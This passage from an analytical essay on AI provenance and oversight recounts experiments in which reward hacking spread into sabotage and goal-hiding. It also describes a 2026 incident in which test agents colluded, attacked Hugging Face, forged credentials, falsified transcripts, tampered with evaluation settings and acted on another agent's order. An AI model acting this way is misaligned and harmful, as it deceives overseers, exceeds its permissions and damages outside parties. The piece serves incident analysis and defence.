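2. They trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on, for instance by making the test program quit early and report success.
3. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained.

When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when it worked as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

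A record of the training prompts would show whether that instruction was included, but not that a line or two of text made so much difference.

Both experiments steered the model toward misbehavior. Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad code, and MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied a description of the tricks and picked tasks that were vulnerable to them. The best evidence from ordinary development is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which examines a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. Attempts to find hidden files, inspect grading code and test the limits of the available tools became more common during the run, and training reinforced them. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, obtained the original through a flaw in the testing interface, copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

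OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behavior. It does not report removing the cheating and retraining the model, which would be the way to find out.

Suppose OpenAI had used every mechanism in the table on that run. The weights would have OpenAI's genuine signature, the data would match its hashes, the training code would come from a reviewed commit, and each replayed step would give the declared result. The records would also accurately list the rewards, including the high reward for the copied package, because the grader did output that reward.

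No mechanism prevents this kind of misalignment. Build provenance, data records and training proofs can help explain it by identifying the code, tasks and graders in use when the behavior started to increase. A signature on the finished weights doesn't help identify the cause or guarantee how the model will behave. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

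### When AI agents act inside the pipeline

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, later investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

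Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out the answers they were supposed to extract, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

A transcript is a kind of provenance record, since it lists the commands an agent ran and their output. Some agents learned to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, with preparations visible earlier in the same transcripts, but it could not rule out subtler ones. If OpenAI had signed every transcript, these 96 would still have had valid signatures, because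 the false entries were there before signing.

Agents also looked for ways to erase earlier entries, but METR saw no sign that any succeeded before its investigation period ended on July 13. An append-only log outside the agents' reach would protect against erasure, but it wouldn't help with entries that were already false when they were logged.

The investigators' own analysis had a provenance problem because it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have the model analyze them. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated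 the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific evidence that the analysis agents lied but says it might not have noticed if they had.

**Valid credentials.** On July 13, agents obtained the signing key of the service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the service accepted. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running a different research model found the key material six days later and made their own credentials. Signature checking worked as designed in both cases because the key was genuine. Many research jobs had already been sharing one login to the service, so even an accurate log entry under that login couldn't show which agent had acted. Giving each agent its own short-lived identity, as Sigstore does for build jobs, would make the logs more informative, at least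 until an agent obtained the key used to issue those identities.

Agents also got the service to store one of their own programs under a trusted program's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. Ordinary provenance would have handled this part of the incident best, because a machine that accepted only the trusted program's exact hash, or its publisher's signature, would have rejected the substitute.

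**Changed evaluation settings.** On July 19, five agents used what earlier agents had left behind to reach OpenAI's research computers, where they altered evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). If an agent makes a test easier and the company then runs it and signs the score, the score will be accurate, but for a test the company didn't choose. An attested evaluation could reveal the change if its report included a hash of the settings and someone compared that hash with an approved value stored where the agents couldn't edit it.

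**Orders from other agents.** OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead. A lineage system would have recorded that the approval came from another agent, not a person, and a separate program could have blocked the action for that reason. But agents that can tamper with the software that carries out their commands might also get around that program, so the table entry is "helps trace" rather than "prevents".

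The other mechanisms are equally useful if the agent uses its access to sign a model, change a dataset, release a package or start a training run, because each records the account, the time and the content. ChainDrop's records helped investigators in this way even though the attacker had a maintainer's real account. Content credentials add nothing here because they usually identify a product rather than the account behind it.

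Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI as a separate threat from human insiders, though an AI agent with a developer's permissions is in much the same position as one. They worry that a misaligned AI could interfere with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. The records would expose the agent about as much as the engineer in the earlier example, but deterrence would work differently because the law can't punish an agent. Requiring two agents to approve each change might offer little protection. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The second approver should be a person, or at least a system that doesn't take messages from the first.

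Monitoring, not provenance, eventually uncovered the activity inside OpenAI. Weeks before that, in late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27 an alert led staff to the agents' improvised board, but the people on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to OpenAI. The company says its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

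### The indirect case for provenance

Someone who cares mainly about misalignment might conclude that all this record-keeping is beside the point. There are four reasons to disagree.

Provenance supports accountability by recording who approved a training run, who saw a warning and who decided to continue, which makes it harder for a company to describe a bad decision as an accident. Banerjee and Aarne want deployment logs to state who gave approval, what testing took place and what behavior the company intended. Such a log would let a reader compare the intended behavior with the actual behavior, but it supports accountability only if someone outside the company, or at least outside the team, can read it.

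Lineage records also let researchers compare training runs. After the break-in, METR argued that investigators of such incidents should be able to search the training data for similar behavior, and that it would help to remove parts of the data, retrain and see what changes, The Decoder reports. Both require the developer to know exactly what was in the run. OpenAI could find out when the cheating increased only because it still had records from training. If the same behavior appeared in two models, lineage could show what they had in common. But retraining a large model is expensive, and researchers can't tell from a long list of differences between two runs which one mattered, as the prompt instruction did in the Anthropic experiments.

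Good records also help rule out an attacker. If a model misbehaves and the records show no sign of swapped weights, undeclared data or unexplained code changes, the training itself becomes the most likely cause. This inference is weaker for disguised poison, which can go unrecognized in declared data.

The fourth and most practical benefit is faster recall. It doesn't appear in the table because it applies to nearly every threat. Once a model turns out to be unsafe, the company has to find every copy and every model made from it. By July 23, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all jobs that used the research model's family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped work on derivative models. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use. A complete lineage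 record could have listed that checkpoint on the first day.

Lineage would also help determine whether the research model influenced OpenAI's public models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. This question was outside the scope of METR's investigation. If OpenAI has recorded which model wrote each synthetic example, it can look this up. Otherwise, it may have to rely on staff's memory of what they used, or on tests of the public models that could easily miss an inherited trait.
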